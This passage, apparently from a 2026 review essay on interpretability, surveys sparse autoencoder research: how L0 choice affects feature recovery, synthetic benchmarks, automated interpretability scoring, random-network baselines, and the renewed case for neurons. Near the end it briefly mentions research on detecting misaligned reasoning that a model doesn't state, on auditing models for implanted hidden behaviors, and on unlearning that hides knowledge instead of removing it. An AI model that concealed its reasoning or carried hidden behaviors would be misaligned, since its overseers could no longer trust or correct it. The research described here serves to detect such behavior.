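In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when the sparsity level is too high or too low. They measured sparsity by L0, the average number of active units per vector, and mostly used a kind of autoencoder that lets the experimenter set L0 directly.

Their smallest dataset had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present 40% of the time, so the correct L0 was 2, and the first feature was correlated with the other four. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five exactly. At 1.8, even an autoencoder that started from the correct solution moved away from it. The dictionary elements for the other four features each picked up some of the first, with the same sign as their correlation with it, but this mixing did not occur when the features were uncorrelated.

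Negative correlations between features are a particular worry because most topics in language rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a dictionary element for French poetry that also includes a negative multiple of the Harry Potter feature's direction.

In a larger dataset, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a correct L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 damaged every element, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training still gave the right features, but starting too low and raising it did not. If the correct L0 is unknown, it seems safer to start too high.

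At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an autoencoder with the true features. Researchers often compare autoencoders by plotting error against sparsity, and such a plot would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

To see why in the fruit example, suppose that fruit occurs alone in 40% of the vectors and together with apple in another 40%, and that only one unit may be active. The true dictionary then misses one of the two features in every apple vector, for an average error of 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated that an element mixing the two in a ratio of 3 to 2 lowers this to 0.154. The dictionary with A and (A + B)/√2 has no error. They also proved more generally that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

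These features were perpendicular, which makes the task easier than the pilot's. The problem persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions. They also found a possible way to choose L0 without knowing the features, which is to minimize the average absolute cosine between dictionary elements. Mixed elements overlap more, and this average was lowest at or near the correct L0 in both versions.

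### Larger benchmarks

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarizes the toy studies as showing that autoencoders generally learn the true features in favorable conditions but fail in specific ways when features form a hierarchy. But most of these studies were small and used different data, so their results are hard to compare.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard set of artificial data that combines superposition, correlation and hierarchy. Its main version has 16,384 features, while the recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 units. This is probably closer to a real language model than the pilot's data, where the dictionary could be as large as the list of features. On this benchmark, as on real models, better reconstruction did not reliably come with better features.

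The matching pursuit autoencoder did especially badly in this respect. It picks elements one at a time and subtracts each from the vector before picking the next. It improved reconstruction by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves. A stronger encoder therefore doesn't necessarily fix the problems of a one-pass encoder, although the iterative model BeFOND did recover more features than its competitors on artificial data with the same number of features.

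*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to test the benchmarks. Besides 35 trained autoencoders, it includes an "oracle" with 4,096 true features and their exact strengths, and three deliberately damaged autoencoders. A good benchmark should tell them apart. Nobody can make this check on a language model.

Sparse autoencoders can also miss the true features for reasons other than hierarchy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. Three recent types of autoencoder, with the right number of units and the right L0, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

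These data were far more crowded than the pilot's. Under Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule of thumb, recovery would need about 200 dimensions here, twice as many as the data had. But TopK autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly in one of the two versions of the data. At least that version therefore contained enough information to recover the features, and the other types of autoencoder failed to extract it.

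### Causal tests of matched features

All of these studies count a feature as recovered if some dictionary element points in nearly the same direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal tested whether the matched elements also have the effects expected of the features. The data came from a small network, like those of Elhage and colleagues, that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal gave the network inputs containing only that feature, set the matched element's coefficient to zero, and measured how the output changed.

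A well-trained TopK autoencoder matched all 22 features with a cosine of at least 0.9. For most of them, removing the matched element changed the right output far more than the other outputs, with a median ratio of 134. But two of the matched elements were never active when their feature was present, despite cosines above 0.999. In a deliberately worse autoencoder, the same was true of three of the 18 matched features.

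The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for the worse autoencoder. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 closest matches were inactive, but the paper describes only one of those 17 as reaching the 0.9 threshold. We wouldn't expect an element to respond to a feature it doesn't match, so three of 18 is the fairer figure.

The two failures in the good autoencoder occurred because the network had stored some features as pairs of opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one element for each pair. Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine, so the element matched both features, even though a ReLU lets it respond to only one. The pilot's score kept the sign and would have counted the other feature as missed. The pilot's random directions also contained no opposite pairs.

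Absorption also leaves an element inactive when its feature is present, but it requires a hierarchy of features, and Bal's data had none. The result is only suggestive, since it comes from one small network and a handful of failures. Still, a single pass through the encoder is enough to count how often a matched element is active when its feature is present, and that count would reveal both problems.

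## What later work found in trained transformers

Researchers can ask whether a dictionary's elements are easier to interpret than neurons, and whether the model uses them to produce its output, even without known features to compare the dictionary with. Sharkey and colleagues answered neither question in their 2022 pilot. They had labeled 31 elements by hand and planned to compare their dictionary with neurons and random directions. Cunningham, Sharkey and three colleagues published such a comparison in September 2023.

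### Scoring descriptions automatically

Cunningham and colleagues kept the pilot's loss and its single ReLU layer, but used the transpose of the encoder matrix as the decoder because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. They mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 dimensions respectively.

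A dictionary has too many elements for people to read them all, so the researchers adapted an automated method that OpenAI had published earlier that year for interpreting neurons.

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the element's coefficient on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest coefficients and ask it to describe what the element responds to.
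3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and have it predict the coefficients in ten more fragments, five with high coefficients and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients. This is the element's interpretability score.

Scores varied among the first five elements of one dictionary, which were in arbitrary order. An element for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict the element's activity.

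The researchers scored 150 dictionary elements from each layer of the smaller model, along with the same number of single coordinates, random directions, principal components and directions from independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, the dictionary elements scored far higher than any of the alternatives. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the dictionary had hardly any advantage. The autoencoders may work less well there, or late elements may be best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

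This comparison provides little evidence about neurons, because the residual stream has none. Its coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected. The researchers also tried the hidden layers of the MLP blocks, where many elements were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many elements as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, so the usable elements did not form an overcomplete dictionary. The early layers were an exception.

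The scores are also weak evidence for superposition, because dictionaries scored about as well when they had fewer elements than the vectors had dimensions. These smaller dictionaries did reconstruct the vectors less accurately than larger ones.

### Replacing Bob with Vanessa

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by editing its activation vectors and observing its predictions on a known task, indirect object identification. If a prompt says that Alice and Bob went to the store and ends with "Alice gave a snack to", the model should predict "Bob" as the next word, or "Vanessa" if the prompt names Vanessa instead of Bob.

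They ran both versions through the 410-million-parameter model. At layer 11, they changed some of the coefficients in the Bob version to their values in the Vanessa version:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

Here x is the activation vector for one token of the Bob version. The coefficient of dictionary element fⱼ is cⱼ in that version and c̄ⱼ in the Vanessa version, and the sum covers only the elements chosen for editing. Adding the difference to x, instead of replacing x with a reconstruction, preserves the part of x that the autoencoder did not capture.

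They measured success by the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and those for the Vanessa version. This divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. An existing search algorithm ranked the elements by how much each one helped, averaged over 50 examples. To bring the predictions equally close, they had to change fewer dictionary elements than principal components, and the edits to the vectors were smaller. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity.

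The BERT study and the pilot provided no evidence of this kind. But principal components are a weak baseline, because there was little reason to expect them to match single features. A direction fitted to distinguish "Bob" from "Vanessa" would have been a harder test. The experiment also covers only one behavior.

The dictionaries also missed information the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the smaller model's layer 2 vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. They also varied the penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The pilot's method for identifying the right dictionary had been to look for a flat stretch in the losses. Cunningham and colleagues took the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the vectors.

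### A model with 512 neurons

A month later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a more direct comparison with neurons. Their transformer had one attention block and one MLP block with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements, and focused on one with 4,096.

*Towards Monosemanticity* tried several classic dictionary learning methods before settling on an autoencoder that it described as similar to Sharkey's. The autoencoder could handle far more data than the classic methods, and its weak encoder reduced the concern that it would recover features the transformer itself can't use.

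Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had used dead units to estimate the number of features, but Bricken and colleagues instead tried to revive them. They regularly reset the encoder weights of units that had stopped responding to match vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. This improved the results, which suggests that many of the units had died because of a training failure.

Later work also used far more data. The pilot had about 150 activation vectors per dictionary element for its estimate of 100,000 features, while even the largest dictionary trained by Bricken and colleagues had about 61,000. They found that more data made the elements seem sharper and easier to interpret. That judgment was subjective, but it fits the later suspicion that the pilot's autoencoders were severely undertrained.

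The neurons in this model were hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical dictionary element, by contrast, is interpretable.

The elements' effects on the transformer's output provide a useful check on whether the model uses them, because the autoencoder learns only from activation vectors and never from that output. If an element seems to represent Korean text, and raising its coefficient makes Korean tokens more likely, training did not aim for that agreement. These effects are also fairly easy to trace in a one-layer transformer, because no later block transforms them.

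Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They thought the similarity of the features they found in different models suggested that features have some existence beyond a single model. Later work on autoencoders that differ only in their random seed complicated this, because many elements appear in only one run. Bricken and colleagues also looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working, comparable to the test loss of an ordinary network, but found nothing satisfactory. The lack of such a measure, which had left the pilot relying on three indirect signs, was still unsolved.

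### Readable elements from random weights

To get a baseline for interpretability scores, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual quality measures, including automated interpretability scores, were similar to those for trained transformers.

A transformer with random weights still gives each token its own embedding and adds it to the residual stream, so a dictionary can contain an element for apostrophes even if no layer has learned anything about them. Heap and colleagues suggested as one explanation that the input data already have features in superposition and that a random network largely preserves them.

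The result weakens the evidence from the automated scores of 2023. The dictionary outscored the alternatives by the widest margin in the early layers, where the activation vectors are still close to the token embeddings. Several of the elements that Cunningham and colleagues described respond to particular tokens, such as periods or the word "the". Their scores are evidence that an autoencoder finds more readable directions than PCA does, but not that the transformer learned those directions.

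Heap and colleagues thought that some of the elements sparse autoencoders find in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an average over the whole dictionary can't show whether it contains such elements. They recommended comparing results with suitable null models, such as the random transformer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as part of a wider problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper lists probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends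 that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives.

The test with Bob and Vanessa is stronger evidence than the interpretability scores, because a random transformer has no tendency to predict the right name and so has no behavior for an edit to transfer. The test is still incomplete by the standard of Meloux and colleagues, because it compared the dictionary only with principal components and a dictionary without sparsity.

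### Practical tasks

If dictionary elements correspond to what a model represents, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting or changing a behavior. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on such tasks. That December, Smith and seven colleagues from the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering toward problems it considered critical for the safe development of advanced AI, and that it wanted to measure its progress empirically.

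One reply is that these tasks don't test what dictionary learning is for. A probe learns to detect one known property from labeled examples, while a dictionary has to describe everything in the activations without labels. Tasks with labels also don't measure whether a dictionary finds patterns that nobody had thought to label.

Later results with neurons offer some support for this reply. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training on labeled data. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So a method without labels can do worse than a supervised one even when it uses no learned dictionary that could cause the gap.

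Still, the reply doesn't explain everything. If a dictionary listed the features a model uses, it should include those relevant to a common task, and a few of its elements should perform nearly as well as a good probe. Weak results suggest that the dictionary is missing these features or splits them up unhelpfully. The failures on artificial data give reason to expect both problems.

### The return to neurons

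In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started scored neurons automatically and, by its most generous measure, found about 1.7% of them interpretable. Three years later, Cammarata argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that the field had given up on neurons too early. The audits found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function and about 7% had two related functions, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

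The essay offers another explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. Cammarata calls it recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to neighboring ones as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture.

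Cammarata also reinterpreted a famous example from image models that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019. A car detector seemed to spread its output over several dog neurons, as if the network were storing "car" in a combination of them. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron uses that combination. Changes to the same model's architecture, with model size and training data held constant, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things.

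That account fits the small language model of 2023 less well, because one of its neurons responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, which don't seem to belong to any one broad concept. The 90% estimate also depends on what counts as one function, so tests of the descriptions are better evidence.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper, tested descriptions of neurons in a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents investigated a neuron by experiment and wrote a description, which the researchers then tested in several ways:

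- A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- In the range of strong activations, replacing the neuron with activations predicted from the description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone after removing it.
- Using the description, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

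These tests are much more thorough than listing top passages. The written examples are close to what Bricken and colleagues had asked for in 2023, and the replacement test measures whether a description captures the part of the neuron's behavior that the model depends on. Random text is an easy contrast, though, because it is usually about something else. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledged that some neurons are polysemantic and that descriptions are more precise for strong activations.

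They argued that the weak activations matter little. Removing the weakest 92.2% on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss by only 2.9%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. As inneratom-ai pointed out, the 92.2% covers only the experts the router chose, not a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same loss.

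The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Part of the apparent selectivity therefore came from grouping the tokens first. Nobody has yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

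Another objection concerns the text researchers use to examine a neuron. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that one purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. A description that holds on ordinary text may fail there. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the dataset.

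### A dictionary in the weights

If most neurons in large models have one main function, there is much less for superposition to explain, which would weaken the premise of the 2022 pilot.

Polysemantic neurons were weak evidence for superposition, because they persist even when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues found this in 2023 by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still responded to several things. To see why, suppose that four features are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

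- If the neuron responds only to feature A, the network predicts perfectly when A is present. Otherwise it has to guess among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to A and B, the network always has to choose between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favors the mixed neuron, although it involves no superposition.

The pilot's language model experiments, however, used the residual stream, so the 2026 work bears more directly on Bricken and colleagues, who decomposed neuron activations. It matters for the stream in another way. As Shone and Dunlap describe it, each neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The stream at any depth is therefore

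x = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + the token's embedding + the outputs of the attention blocks

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layers below and wⱼ is the vector it adds. The first term has the same form as Φα in the sparse linear model, but the dictionary comes from the model's weights, so nobody has to learn it. It is also highly overcomplete, since the neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions. The coefficients can be negative, but counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does, turns each neuron into two elements with non-negative coefficients.

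This dictionary is useful only if its elements mean the same thing wherever they appear. Shone and Dunlap tested this in Part 1 of their study by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Yun and colleagues had assumed something similar about BERT when they trained one dictionary for all its layers.

The neuron results do little to undermine the pilot's picture of a residual stream with more directions than dimensions, but they raise doubts about whether researchers need to train an autoencoder to find those directions.

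A learned dictionary could still give a shorter description than the neurons do. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, across all its layers, to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A learned dictionary might represent such a fact with one or a few elements. It can also cover what the embeddings and attention blocks add to the residual stream, which the neurons leave out.

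The difference may matter less for explaining a particular output. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, so they traced circuits, the chains of components behind an output, directly through the neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Neurons have not yet replaced learned dictionaries. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap wrote that most interpretability tools rely on learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activations in words. Few rely on neurons. Anthropic was still developing the method in June, when it published an update on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed. These presumably average activations over a turn of a conversation.

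Some organizations have nevertheless reduced their commitment to dictionary learning. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a desktop tool for changing a language model's behavior through dictionary elements. The company retired the demo and the programming interface in February 2026. The retirement alone is weak evidence about the method, since companies retire products for many reasons.

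Anthropic's change of direction is clearer. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team's main goal had long been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't state and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. These tasks don't require a complete list of features.

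In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received further training. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
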